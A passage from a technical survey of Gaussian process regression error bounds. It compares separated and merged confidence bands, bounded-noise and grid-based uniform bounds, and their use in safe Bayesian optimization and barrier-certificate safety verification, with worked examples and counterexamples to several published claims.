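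They also suggested that an engineer can use the limit σ_M²/N on the variance at an input with N readings to plan how many readings to take. With noise of standard deviation 1, for example, 25 readings at an input reduce the standard deviation of the noise-induced error there to 0.2 or less.

### The bound, and why it is narrower

The bound by Molodchyk and colleagues has the half-width

B·√(σ²(x) − σ_WK²(x)) + √(2 ln(2/δ))·σ_WK(x).

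They set ϱ = σ_M, so the square root in the exploration term equals σ̃(x), and the proof given earlier covers that term. The noise term takes one more step. If the measured inputs and x are fixed in advance, Mᵀh(x) is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance σ_WK²(x). Such a variable stays within ±c with probability at least

1 − 2 exp( −c²/(2σ_WK²(x)) ).

Setting this equal to 1 − δ and solving for c gives the noise term. The same argument works for sub-Gaussian noise if σ_M² is the variance proxy.

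With δ = 0.001, the multiplier is 3.90 regardless of the number of readings. If the noise is exactly Gaussian, 3.29 is enough, so the noise term is almost a fifth wider than necessary.

The new bound's multiplier can be written as √(ln 4 + 2 ln(1/δ)). Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier, for ϱ = σ_M, has ln det(I + K/σ_M²) in place of ln 4, so it is larger whenever the determinant exceeds 4. The older bound also uses σ(x) in both terms, whereas the new one uses σ̃(x) and σ_WK(x). Neither can exceed σ(x), because their squares add up to σ²(x). The new band is therefore narrower at every input when the determinant exceeds 4. Faulwasser and Molodchyk had seen in their plots that σ_WK stayed below σ, but had left the proof open.

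The 2021 bound from Fiedler and colleagues, which separates only the noise term, already contains σ_WK(x), though they did not identify it as a variance of this kind. Its multiplier has t + 2√(t ln(1/δ)) where the new bound's multiplier has ln 4, or about 1.39. The older multiplier is always larger with two or more measurements, and with one measurement it is larger for any δ below one half.

The determinant condition is usually easy to meet. After one measurement the determinant is 1 + k(x₁,x₁)/σ_M², which is 101 in the running example, and further measurements never lower it. The condition can fail only when there are few measurements and the noise is large compared with the function's expected variation.

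Molodchyk and colleagues conclude that, for any given data set, the new band certifies every setting that the older bands certify, and possibly more. But two runs of an optimizer soon collect different data, so the proof does not show which run will have the larger safe region later.

### The experiment

The test used the same cubic, g(x) = 0.01x³ − 0.2x² + 0.2x, on the interval from −5 to 5, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The algorithm had to find the maximum of g, which is 0.0513 near x = 0.52, without evaluating any input where g falls below −5.168. Only inputs below about −4.22 are unsafe. The algorithm started with one known safe input, x = 5, where g is −2.75.

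At every step, the algorithm maximized μ(x) + η(x), the upper edge of the band for g, over the inputs that the band certified as safe. If the band certified no input, the algorithm used x = 5. Molodchyk and colleagues ran it 100 times for 100 steps with each of the three bounds, using B = 3 and δ = 0.001. They measured the *cumulative regret*, the sum over all steps of the gap between the maximum of g and the value of g at the chosen input.

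The safe region stopped growing after about 20 steps with the new bound, but with the older bounds it took much longer to stop growing and ended up smaller. Mean cumulative regret after 100 steps was 116.92 percent higher with Abbasi-Yadkori's bound than with the new one, and 210.22 percent higher with the halfway bound.

The start of a run explains much of this. Before any data arrive, no input passes, so the algorithm repeats x = 5 until at least that input passes. Each repetition adds 2.80 to the regret. If the readings average to the true value, the published settings imply that the new bound needs 3 readings, Abbasi-Yadkori's needs 10 and the halfway bound needs 19. The regrets follow the same order.

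The halfway bound did worst even though it separates the noise term, because its multiplier grows like √t. The two older bounds ranked in the opposite order in the control test by Teutsch and colleagues, because most states there were far from any data. The kernel value fell to 0.14 within a tenth of a unit, on a domain four units long. In the cubic test, the whole domain is less than three length scales long, so a few readings leave little of it unexplored and the size of the noise multiplier determines the outcome.

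Two features of the set-up limit what we can conclude from the regret figures. First, the algorithm uses the band for g both to test safety and to choose the next input. A wide band therefore certifies fewer inputs and sends the algorithm to uncertain inputs more often, and the regret mixes these effects. Second, the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel contains no nonzero polynomials, so the cubic has no finite norm. Molodchyk and colleagues got B = 3 from a weighted sum of kernel functions that approximates the cubic. The approximation may be very close, but strictly speaking the theorem does not cover the function in the test.

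### How much of the gain comes from separation

The new bound differs from Abbasi-Yadkori's in two ways. It separates exploration error from noise-induced error, and its guarantee is weaker because it holds only pointwise and assumes that the inputs do not depend on the noise. The experiment changed both together, so it cannot show which of them lowered the regret.

The bound in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) would have been a fairer comparison. That paper had already proved the same split of the posterior variance into an exploration part and a noise part, but it then bounded both errors by multiples of σ(x), which merged them under one multiplier. For ϱ = σ_M, the half-width is (B + √(2 ln(2/δ)))·σ(x), with δ halved to cover both sides of the band. The bound is pointwise and, like the new bound, needs inputs that are independent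 of the noise.

The table compares this bound with Abbasi-Yadkori's, the new one, and the unmerged band derived in the discussion of Abbasi-Yadkori's proof. The unmerged band separates the errors and keeps the uniform guarantee. The first three numeric columns give half-widths in the running example. The last column gives the number of readings needed before each band certifies x = 5 in the cubic test, again with readings that average to the true value.

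| Band | At the measured input | At distance 2 | At a measured input, with 100 readings far apart | Readings needed at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, uniform (Abbasi-Yadkori) | 0.925 | 9.29 | 2.67 | 10 |
| Merged, pointwise (Vakili and colleagues) | 0.885 | 8.90 | 0.885 | 8 |
| Separated, uniform (unmerged band) | 0.477 | 5.01 | 2.22 | 4 |
| Separated, pointwise (Molodchyk and colleagues) | 0.436 | 5.01 | 0.436 | 3 |

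After one reading, separating the two errors reduces the half-width at the measured input by about 0.45 under either guarantee, while using the weaker guarantee reduces it by only 0.04. At distance 2 from that input, the separated bands have the same width to two decimals under both guarantees. The pattern is similar at the start of the cubic test, where separation saves five or six readings and the weaker guarantee saves one or two.

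With a hundred readings far apart, separation still saves 0.45, but the weaker guarantee now saves more, 1.78, because the uniform multiplier has grown to 21.8 while the pointwise one is still 3.90. Separation's share of the gain therefore depends on how much the data have raised the determinant. It is large early in a search and on short domains, and it can be small after many readings over a wide domain.

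### The input that the optimizer chooses

Molodchyk and colleagues also claim that the input chosen at each step meets the safety constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof applies the pointwise guarantee to the chosen input, but that guarantee only covers an input fixed before the noise occurs. The optimizer chooses after seeing the noisy data, so it may pick an input that passes the safety check only because the confidence band is wrong there.

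The running example yields a counterexample. Suppose we measure 1,000 inputs once each, and they are so far apart that the kernel value between any two is practically zero. Let f be 0.001 at each of them, just over the limit of 0, so all of them are unsafe. Another input, far from the rest and not measured, is known to be safe. A function with these values can have a norm far below B = 5, so every assumption holds.

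At each measured input the half-width is 0.436. The input wrongly passes if the noise in its reading is below −0.441, which is 4.41 standard deviations below zero and has a probability of about five in a million. This is far below δ = 0.001, so the pointwise guarantee holds. Because the band is wider everywhere else, no other input can pass unless one of the measured inputs does. The algorithm therefore tries an unsafe input whenever at least one of the thousand measured inputs passes. The probability of this is about 0.5 percent, five times the promised limit. With 10,000 such inputs, it is about 5 percent.

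The example is artificial, since a safe search would not have measured a thousand unsafe inputs. It refutes the general claim but does not show that the cubic runs were unsafe. Neighbouring inputs share most of their error under a smooth kernel, so a domain of less than three length scales acts like a handful of separate inputs. The band also has some reserve, as the five-in-a-million figure shows, and this may well have been enough in the experiment. Molodchyk and colleagues report regret and the size of the safe region, but not how many trials broke the constraint.

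The guarantee weakens further over repeated steps. Even if the claim held at every step, the chance of at least one unsafe trial in 100 steps could be as high as 10 percent. In their 2024 study of SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues therefore require a band that holds at all inputs and all steps simultaneously.

Teutsch and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three inventors of the bound, acknowledge that the 2025 bound does not hold uniformly over inputs and restate it as an explicitly nonuniform theorem. They trace the failure to the step that makes the band narrow. The older proofs use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the noise from x, but the 2025 proof bounds Mᵀh(x) directly, and this is a different random quantity at every x. Teutsch and colleagues restore uniformity with a grid over the domain, which requires a larger multiplier.

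The proof treats h(x) as fixed, but in safe Bayesian optimization each new input depends on earlier readings, so h(x) depends on their noise. Mᵀh(x) then need not be Gaussian with variance σ_WK²(x), and a grid alone does not fix this. Molodchyk and colleagues left dependent inputs to future work, and Vakili and colleagues had posed the open problem of whether a multiplier as small as theirs could remain valid for such inputs. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) still uses the smaller multiplier only for inputs independent of the noise, and otherwise uses a larger one that grows with the information gain.

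## Bounds for bounded noise and the certification of control systems

Measurement noise often has a hard limit, because software rejects outliers and a machine cannot move arbitrarily far in one time step. In *Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) assume only that the noise v has zero mean and never exceeds a known size σ_v. This limit allows an error bound that holds with certainty, as well as one that holds with high probability.

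### Two bounds

Both bounds start from the split into exploration error and noise-induced error. At a fixed input x, the noise-induced error is the sum of the terms h_i(x)v_i, each of which lies between −σ_v|h_i(x)| and σ_v|h_i(x)|. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far a sum of independent, bounded, zero-mean variables strays from zero. It leads to the half-width

σ(x)·√(B² − c*) + σ_v‖h(x)‖·√(2 ln(2/δ)),

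which holds with probability at least 1 − δ at each input. The number c* comes from the data. The noise term is the same as in the Wiener kernel bound, with σ_v as the noise level.

For a bound that holds with certainty, Reed and colleagues consider the worst case, in which every v_i has size σ_v and pushes the estimate in the same direction. The half-width is then

σ(x)·√(B² − c*) + σ_v·Σ|h_i(x)|.

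With 15 readings or fewer, the certain bound is never wider than the probabilistic bound for δ = 0.001. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the absolute weights is at most √t·‖h(x)‖, and √t is then smaller than √(2 ln(2/δ)) = 3.90, the factor that multiplies ‖h(x)‖ in the probabilistic bound. With many readings at one input, the probabilistic noise term there shrinks like 1/√t, but the certain one stays near σ_v because all the errors might equal σ_v, and averaging would not remove them.

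### How the outputs tighten the exploration term

The exploration term here differs from Bσ̃(x), the limit that Molodchyk and colleagues use. Its proof changes the inner product of the function space to

⟨f, g⟩ − **f**ᵀ(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹**g**,

where **f** and **g** contain the values of f and g at the measured inputs. For g = k(·,x), this expression equals f(x) − **f**ᵀh(x), which is the exploration error. The new squared norm of k(·,x) is σ²(x), and that of f is ‖f‖² − **f**ᵀ(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹**f**. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the exploration error to σ(x) times the square root of B² − **f**ᵀ(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹**f**.

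The subtracted quantity is the part of the norm that f has already used up to reach its values at the measured inputs. Nobody knows **f**, but each of its entries lies within σ_v of the measured output. Reed and colleagues therefore define c* as the smallest value of

(y − v)ᵀ(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹(y − v)

over all noise vectors v with entries between −σ_v and σ_v. This is a convex quadratic program with one variable per reading. The true noise is one of the candidates, so c* cannot exceed the quantity it replaces. Setting c* = 0 is also valid and saves the computation.

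In the running example, with σ_v = 0.1, a single reading of 5 at zero gives c* = 23.8. This reduces √(B² − c*) from 5 to 1.11, and the exploration term at distance 2 also falls from 5.00 to 1.11. A function needs almost all of the norm allowed by B to be close to 5 at zero, which leaves little for variation elsewhere. The limit Bσ̃(x) does not depend on the outputs, so it stays at 5.00.

If the reading is 0, then c* = 0 and the exploration term is Bσ(x), which is ten times Bσ̃(x) at the measured input. Both limits hold with certainty, so an engineer can use the smaller one at each input without weakening the guarantee.

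The benefit of c* depends on how tightly B bounds ‖f‖, because c* cannot exceed ‖f‖². If B is twice ‖f‖, √(B² − c*) stays above 0.86B whatever the data.

### Why the ridge parameter becomes free

Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems*, had already used a bound that holds with certainty. Its half-width is

σ(x)·√(B² − yᵀ(K + σ_v²I)⁻¹y + t), with ϱ = σ_v.

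This bound merges the two errors. It rests on an identity from the work of Srinivas and colleagues. In the norm from Abbasi-Yadkori's proof that also penalizes values at the measured inputs, the squared size of f − μ is

‖f‖² − yᵀ(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹y + Σ v_i²/ϱ².

For ϱ = σ_v, the last sum is at most t. For other values of ϱ, the limit is tσ_v²/ϱ², which is 25t when ϱ = σ_v/5. That larger number multiplies σ(x) everywhere, including far from the data. In the separated bounds, σ_v multiplies the weights directly and is never divided by ϱ, so the ridge parameter need not match the noise level.

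The table gives half-widths in the running example when every reading at zero returns 0, so c* = 0. The probabilistic rows use δ = 0.001.

| Bound | ϱ | 1 reading, at x = 0 | 1 reading, at x = 2 | 100 readings, at x = 0 | 100 readings, at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, certain | 0.1 | 0.507 | 5.10 | 0.112 | 11.2 |
| Separated, certain | 0.1 | 0.597 | 5.00 | 0.150 | 5.00 |
| Separated, certain | 0.02 | 0.200 | 5.00 | 0.110 | 5.00 |
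| Separated, probabilistic | 0.1 | 0.884 | 5.01 | 0.089 | 5.00 |
| Separated, probabilistic | 0.02 | 0.490 | 5.01 | 0.049 | 5.00 |

If the ridge parameter stays the same, separation alone makes the certain bound slightly wider at the measured input. The gain there comes from the smaller ϱ, which reduces σ(x). Much of that gain compensates for using σ(x) where σ̃(x) would be enough. With Bσ̃(x) as the exploration term, the certain half-width after one reading is 0.149 even at ϱ = 0.1. Teutsch and colleagues combine that exploration term with the Hoeffding term in their pointwise theorem.

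The merged bound gets worse far from the data as readings accumulate, because t grows under the root. Hashimoto and colleagues prevent this by intersecting the bands from all earlier data sets. Each band is certain to contain the function, so their intersection is too. This step reduces the 11.2 in the table to 5.10 or less. The formula that Reed and colleagues use for comparison omits it.

The paper illustrates the role of ϱ with 20 samples of y = x sin x + v, where |v| < 0.5 and B = 40. The separated bounds use ϱ = 0.1, while the bound from Hashimoto and colleagues requires ϱ = 0.5. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem fixes ϱ² at 1 + 2/t, which is 1.1 for 20 samples, however small the noise is. For a kernel that equals 1 at distance zero, the posterior standard deviation at an isolated sample is 0.10, 0.45 or 0.72, respectively. Multiplying by B gives about 4, 18 and 29, while the function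 itself stays between −5.5 and 8 on the interval from 0 to 10. Neighbouring samples reduce all three figures. In the paper's plots, the separated certain bound is tightest for ϱ between σ_v/10 and σ_v/5.

### Benchmarks

Reed and colleagues compared the bounds on four simulated systems, with uniform noise of up to 0.1 per output (0.2 for the five-state car). The table gives half-widths summed over the outputs and averaged over 10,000 test points. The merged 95 percent bound is Abbasi-Yadkori's, and the separated bounds use ϱ = σ_v/5. A *deep kernel* passes both inputs through a neural network before comparing them.

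| System (readings) | Kernel | Merged, certain | Separated, certain | Merged, 95% | Separated, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state linear (100) | Standard | 1.45 | 0.86 | 5.72 | 0.57 |
| | Deep | 0.45 | 0.36 | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Two-state nonlinear (200) | Standard | 1.68 | 1.23 | 7.47 | 0.94 |
| | Deep | 0.53 | 0.39 | 3.79 | 0.22 |
| Three-state car (400) | Standard | 2.34 | 1.96 | 9.61 | 1.13 |
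| | Deep | 0.49 | 0.44 | 2.82 | 0.12 |
| Five-state car (250) | Standard | 11.7 | 10.33 | 14.0 | 5.60 |
| | Deep | 1.54 | 1.48 | 4.34 | 0.46 |

The two certain bounds are the fairest to compare because they share the same assumptions and guarantee. Separation, together with the freer choice of ϱ, narrows the band by 12 to 41 percent with the standard kernel and by 4 to 26 percent with the deep one. However, a poor choice of ϱ can make the band wider than the merged bound's. With ϱ = σ_v/10, the certain half-width for the five-state car under the standard kernel is 13.0, compared with 11.7 for the merged bound. The estimate is also less accurate because it follows the noise more closely, and its actual error is 0.68, compared with 0.30 for ϱ = σ_v.

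The probabilistic bounds differ far more, by factors of 2.5 to 10 with the standard kernel and 9 to 24 with the deep kernel. Reed and colleagues attribute this to their narrower class of noise and to their bound's fuller use of the kernel. But part of the gap arises because Abbasi-Yadkori's bound is uniform, which is a stronger guarantee than Reed's pointwise bound.

Part of the gap also arises because the comparison replaces ln det(I + K/ϱ²) in Abbasi-Yadkori's bound with a term that grows like t/ϱ², which is much larger when ϱ is small. With this term, the half-width for the two-state linear system rises from 5.72 to 44.7 when ϱ falls to σ_v/5, so the comparison uses ϱ² = 1 + 2/t. If the kernel's largest value is 1, the determinant itself would give at most 2.7 instead of 44.7. The separated bound's advantage on this system would then be a factor of less than 5 instead of 10. A merged bound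 can therefore also benefit from a small ridge parameter where the data are dense.

### What a learned kernel does to the norm bound

The deep kernel produces the narrowest bands in the table. For the two-state linear system, the 95 percent half-width averages 0.075 per output, less than the noise limit of 0.1. The comparison between kernels is uneven, however, because Reed and colleagues trained the deep kernel's networks on 1,000 to 10,000 points for these systems, while the regression with either kernel used only the 100 to 400 readings in the table.

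Changing the kernel also changes the function space, so B must bound the norm of f in the new space. f belongs to that space only if f(x) = g(ψ(x)), where ψ is the network and g lies in the standard kernel's space. The norm of f is then the smallest norm of any such g. If f is 1 at one input and −1 at another one unit away, its norm under the running example's kernel is at least 1.78. If the network maps those two inputs to points 0.1 apart, the norm under the new kernel is at least 14.2, so B = 5 is no longer valid.

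Reed and colleagues argue that a well-behaved network can keep the old B valid. They rely on a proposition by Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, which limits the norm of f to

max|f(x)| / √(min k(x,x′)).

A deep kernel usually has a larger minimum, so the formula gives a smaller limit on the norm. For the two-state linear system, the smallest value found at 50,000 test points rose from about 2·10⁻⁸ to at least 0.12 with a deep kernel.

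But the proposition is false. In an earlier example, a function equals 1 and −1 at two inputs 0.2 apart. If the domain is the interval between them, the smoothest function with those values stays between −1 and 1, and the kernel never falls below 0.96. The formula therefore limits the norm to 1.02, while the actual norm is 7.1. The proof by Jackson and colleagues compares two matrices entry by entry, which does not establish the inequality it needs when the weights have mixed signs. The criterion can even change in the wrong direction. In the example where the network moves two inputs closer together, the smallest kernel value between them rises from 0.37 to 0.99 while the required norm grows eightfold.

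Reed and colleagues used B = 10 in their experiments, whereas this formula would give about 7,500 for the two-state linear system under the standard kernel. They estimated B with a method from Hashimoto and colleagues, raised the estimate as a precaution and checked it empirically. A linear function has no finite norm under a squared-exponential kernel, for the same reason as the cubic in the Wiener kernel experiment, so strictly no B is valid for this system. Reed and colleagues also chose the size of each network by testing whether the error bounds held, which requires the true function. An engineer with an unknown system does not have that function.

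Training the kernel can weaken the probabilistic bound in another way. Reed and colleagues suggest training the network on a large data set and using a small subset of it for the regression. The weights h(x) then depend on the noise in the subset's readings, but Hoeffding's inequality requires fixed weights. The certain bound still holds, provided B is valid for the learned kernel, because it covers every noise vector within the limit.

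### Certifying that a system stays safe

Suppose a system moves from state x to f(x) + v at each step, where f is unknown and v is random noise. A *stochastic barrier function* b assigns every state a nonnegative number that is at least 1 outside the safe set and at most a small number p at the starting states. If the expected value of b after one step is at most b(x) + q from every safe state x, the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − p − qN. The system can leave the safe set only if b rises from at most p to at least 1, which is unlikely within N steps when b increases by at most q per step on average and qN is small.

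Since f is unknown, Reed and colleagues divide the safe set into small regions. In each region, they require the inequality to hold for every value of f(x) within the region's largest half-width of μ(x). A wider band includes next states closer to the edge of the safe set, which increases q.

They tested this with deep kernels on two systems:

- An inverted pendulum from Gymnasium, a collection of simulated control tasks, under a controller taken from a public leaderboard. The safe set allows angles of up to 0.5 radians and angular velocities of up to 1.1 radians per second. The noise limit is 0.1 degrees for the angle and 0.1 degrees per second for the velocity. The networks had 50,000 training points and the regression used 600 readings.
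- A linear system with four states, each of which must stay between −0.7 and 0.7. The noise limit is 0.05 per state, with 20,000 training points and 200 readings.

The paper reports q and the certified probability for one step, and the formula gives the values for ten steps.

| Bound | Pendulum: q | 1 step | 10 steps | Four-state: q | 1 step | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, certain | 0.499 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.249 | 0.75 | 0 |
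| Separated, certain | 0.077 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.172 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Separated, 95% | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With Abbasi-Yadkori's bound or Chowdhury and Gopalan's, the certified probability for both systems is zero after three steps.

The pendulum comparison favours the separated bounds. The pendulum's noise is so small that the calculation needed ϱ > σ_v to remain stable, which makes the merged bound allow for more noise than there is. For the four-state system, all bounds used ϱ = σ_v, and separation reduced q by about a third.

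That system is always safe when it starts within 0.1 of the origin, as it does in the test. From the published matrix, the largest coordinate after each step is at most 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.05, so it never exceeds 0.5. But the separated certain bound certifies only 83 percent for one step and nothing from the sixth step on.

The 0.999 in the last row is not directly comparable with the numbers above it, because it holds only if the band is correct, and the paper claims 95 percent confidence in the band. Allowing for the chance that the band is wrong lowers the figure to about 0.949. For one step of the pendulum, this is hardly better than the 0.92 that holds with certainty, but over ten steps the advantage is large.

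### The corollary that is not uniform

The claimed 95 percent confidence also requires the band to be correct at every safe state simultaneously, because the barrier inequality must hold at all of them. Reed and colleagues rely on a corollary titled "Uniform Error Bounds", which replaces the half-width at each input of a set with the largest half-width in the set, but Teutsch and colleagues point out in a footnote that the result is still pointwise.

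Taking the largest half-width makes failure at each input less likely, but the chances of failure at different inputs can still add up, as they can with any pointwise band.

Suppose f is zero and the data contain 100 readings at each of 100 inputs, which are too far apart to influence each other. Let every noise value be 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and take B = 5, ϱ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The half-width is 0.032 at all of these inputs, so using the largest half-width changes nothing. The band fails at an input when at least 67 of its 100 noise values have the same sign. This has a probability of 0.09 percent, so the pointwise guarantee holds easily. But the chance that the band fails at one or more of the 100 inputs is 8 percent, which exceeds the promised 5 percent. With 1,000 inputs, the chance is 58 percent.

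The stated confidence of the certificates in the table's last row is therefore unproven, although the band may well have been correct in these experiments. The certain bounds do not have this problem because they hold at all inputs at once.

A repair need not increase the noise multiplier very much. The pendulum's safe set has 1,600 regions and the model has two outputs, so dividing δ by 3,200 covers one point per region for both outputs. This raises the multiplier from 2.72 to 4.85. The states between those points need a separate bound on how much the noise-induced error can change over a short distance.

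## Separate bounds that hold over the whole input domain

Dividing δ among many inputs repairs a pointwise band at those inputs, but not at the inputs between them. Teutsch and colleagues extend the repair to the whole domain while keeping exploration error and noise-induced error apart. For sub-Gaussian noise and inputs fixed in advance, their half-width after t readings is

Bσ̃(x) + β_t·σ_M‖h(x)‖ + Δ_t,

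and with probability at least 1 − δ it holds for every x and every t at once. The exploration term needed no new work, because the limit Bσ̃(x) holds with certainty at every input. Only the noise term had to become uniform, which requires a larger multiplier β_t and a small extra term Δ_t.

### From one input to all of them

The proof begins with the pointwise argument from the Wiener kernel bound. At a fixed input x, the absolute value of the weighted noise sum Mᵀh(x) exceeds c·σ_M‖h(x)‖ with probability at most 2 exp(−c²/2).

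The next step covers the domain with a grid of Z points, so that every input lies within a distance ζ of a grid point. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. The proof therefore allows each grid point a failure probability of δ/(2π_t Z) after t readings, where π_t = π²t²/6. The reciprocals of the π_t add up to 1, so the failures over all grid points and all t add up to δ/2. Solving for c gives

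β_t = √( 2 ln(4π_t Z/δ) ).

To cover the gaps, let x′ be the grid point nearest to x, and suppose that moving one input of the kernel by a distance d changes the kernel's value by at most L·d. (The theorem also allows kernels that change by at most L·d^p for some other power p.) For the kernel in the running example, L = 0.858. Two quantities change between x′ and x. One is the length of the weight vector. The proof shows that ϱ‖h(x)‖ and ϱ‖h(x′)‖ differ by at most half the RKHS distance between the kernel's bumps at x and x′, which is at most √(Lζ/2). The other is the noise sum itself. It changes by at most Lζ times the sum of the absolute entries of (K + ϱ²I)⁻¹M, and the remaining δ/2 pays for a limit on that sum. Together these changes give the *discretization term*

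Δ_t = β_t·(σ_M/ϱ)·√(Lζ/2) + σ_M·t·Lζ·√( 2 ln(4π_t t/δ) ).

The second summand contains a mistake. The proof assumes that the eigenvalues of (K + ϱ²I)⁻¹ never exceed 1, but they can reach 1/ϱ². With ϱ = 0.1, two readings at the same input produce an eigenvalue of 100. Dividing the summand by ϱ² repairs the proof, and a slightly finer grid offsets the increase. For 1,000 readings on a domain of length 10, with the example's other values and Δ_t held at 0.001, the multiplier rises only from 9.13 to 9.27.

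### What a finer grid costs

A finer grid shrinks Δ_t but raises β_t because it has more points. The table shows this for the running example, with one reading at zero and a domain of length 10.

| ζ | Grid points | Multiplier β | Δ | Half-width at the measured input | Half-width at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 500 | 5.48 | 0.362 | 0.954 | 5.37 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50,000 | 6.26 | 0.041 | 0.711 | 5.05 |
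| 10⁻⁶ | 5 million | 6.96 | 0.005 | 0.743 | 5.02 |
| 4·10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 7.40 | 0.001 | 0.783 | 5.01 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 50 billion | 8.18 | 0.00005 | 0.859 | 5.01 |

These grid points are used only in the proof, so nothing has to be evaluated at them. Their number enters β through a logarithm under a square root, so a grid of 50 billion points makes the band at the measured input only a fifth wider than the best grid does. Teutsch and colleagues set Δ to 0.001 in most of their simulations. In the example, this gives a ζ of about 4·10⁻⁸ after one reading and 3·10⁻⁸ after a thousand. They found that other values of Δ had little effect on the average width as long as Δ was small.

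The grid is finer than necessary for this kernel. The general proof allows ‖h(x)‖ to change in proportion to √ζ, but for a smooth kernel that depends only on the distance between its inputs, the change is proportional to ζ. The paper mentions this improvement but doesn't use it. With it, 24,000 grid points would give Δ = 0.001 in the example, with a multiplier of 6.14 and a half-width of 0.66 at the measured input.

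### Where the gain survives

The table below compares the bound with earlier ones for Δ = 0.001. The unmerged band is the variant of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound that separates the two errors and keeps the original multiplier.

| Band | Guarantee | 1 reading, at the measured input | 1 reading, at distance 2 | 100 readings at zero, at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged (Abbasi-Yadkori) | Uniform | 0.925 | 9.29 | 0.098 |
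| Grid (Teutsch and colleagues) | Uniform | 0.783 | 5.01 | 0.087 |
| Unmerged | Uniform | 0.477 | 5.01 | 0.048 |
| Separated (Molodchyk and colleagues) | Pointwise | 0.436 | 5.01 | 0.039 |

At the measured input, the pointwise band is 0.49 narrower than the merged one. Using a grid to make the pointwise band uniform reduces this difference to 0.14, or by about 70 percent. At distance 2, the difference doesn't shrink, because the noise term there is only 0.013 even with the larger multiplier.

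Most of the loss near the data comes from the grid argument, not from requiring the bound to hold at every input. With a single reading, the noise-induced error at every input is the same random number M₁ times a known weight h(x). A limit on M₁ therefore limits the error at all inputs at once, and making the bound uniform should not widen it. Boole's inequality does not use this connection. It allows for a separate chance of failure at each of the 120 million grid points, and their number contributes 37.2 of the 54.7 in β². The determinant in the unmerged band does reflect the connection, since readings that carry the same information add little to it.

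The advantage reverses as data accumulate across the domain. β_t rises only from 7.4 to 9.1 between 1 and 1,000 readings. The determinant's multiplier starts at 4.3, exceeds β_t after about a dozen evenly spaced readings, and reaches about 12.4 after a thousand. In three dimensions, a hundred readings can all lie far apart, and the determinant's multiplier is then 21.8, compared with about 12.5 for the grid. When the inputs are fixed in advance, an engineer can give each band half of δ and use the narrower band at each input.

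If f is a weighted sum of n known basis functions, a bound on the error in the weights covers every input at once, so no grid is needed. Teutsch and colleagues prove such a bound, in which n replaces Z inside the logarithm and the noise term has an extra factor of √n. If the data keep covering every direction of the weight space, the exploration part of this bound shrinks as 1/t and the noise part as 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

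### Noise that is not sub-Gaussian, or not independent

The grid argument works for any noise whose weighted sums satisfy a concentration inequality at a fixed input. This flexibility is the other main contribution of Teutsch and colleagues. The table lists the noise terms without their discretization terms, where q = ln(4π_t Z/δ) and ‖h‖_∞ is the largest absolute weight in h(x).

| What is known about the noise | Noise term |
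|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ_M² | √(2q)·σ_M‖h‖ |
| Never larger than m, standard deviation s | The smaller of √(2q)·m‖h‖ and √(2q)·s‖h‖ + (2q/3)·m‖h‖_∞ |
| Sub-exponential with parameters ν and α | The larger of √(2q)·ν‖h‖ and 2q·α‖h‖_∞ |
| Variance at most σ_M² | √(2π_t Z/δ)·σ_M‖h‖ |
| Sub-Gaussian with correlations, matrix variance proxy C | √(2q)·√(hᵀCh) |

For bounded noise, the bound can use either Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the limit m, or Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the standard deviation s. Bernstein's inequality helps when the noise is usually far below its limit and the estimate averages many readings. Suppose m = 0.1 and s = 0.02 in the running example. After one reading, the noise term at the measured input is about 1.95 with Bernstein's inequality and 0.73 with Hoeffding's. After a hundred readings at that input, no single weight exceeds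 0.01, and the terms are 0.04 with Bernstein's and 0.09 with Hoeffding's.

*Sub-exponential noise* has heavier tails than sub-Gaussian noise. The average of exp(λM_i) must stay below exp(ν²λ²/2) only for |λ| up to 1/α, whereas sub-Gaussian noise must satisfy such a limit for every λ. Laplace noise with standard deviation 0.1 meets the condition with ν = 0.141 and α = 0.1. After one reading in the example, the noise term at the measured input is about 5.4, so the band there is no tighter than the assumption |f(x)| ≤ 5. After a hundred readings the term is 0.12, compared with 0.09 for sub-Gaussian noise with σ_M = 0.1, so averaging removes most of the increase caused by the heavier tails.

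When only the *variance* is known to be bounded, the proof has to use Chebyshev's inequality, and the multiplier grows with the square root of the number of grid points. With the grid of 120 million points, it is about 600,000. A coarser grid does not make the bound useful. In one dimension, halving ζ doubles Z, and the two effects cancel in the first summand of Δ. That summand stays near 84 in the example whatever the grid, although the function's values must lie between −5 and 5. The pointwise version has a multiplier of √(1/δ) = 31.6, and Teutsch and colleagues suggest it as a practical alternative with a weaker guarantee.

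In 2019, Chowdhury and Gopalan proposed another way to handle heavy tails. Their method sets every output larger than a threshold b_t in absolute value to zero, then applies a merged bound like Abbasi-Yadkori's to the resulting bounded outputs. If the average squared output is at most v², the threshold is b_t = v·t^(1/4). The noise term is the product of 3b_t/ϱ, the square root from Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, and σ(x). Teutsch and colleagues combine the same truncation with their separated bound, which gives a noise term of (2β_t + √2)·b_t‖h(x)‖ and a discretization term. Both versions require a limit on the outputs, and therefore on f, and both scale the noise term by the size of the outputs instead of the size of the noise. If f is large and the noise is small, most of the resulting width is unrelated to the noise.

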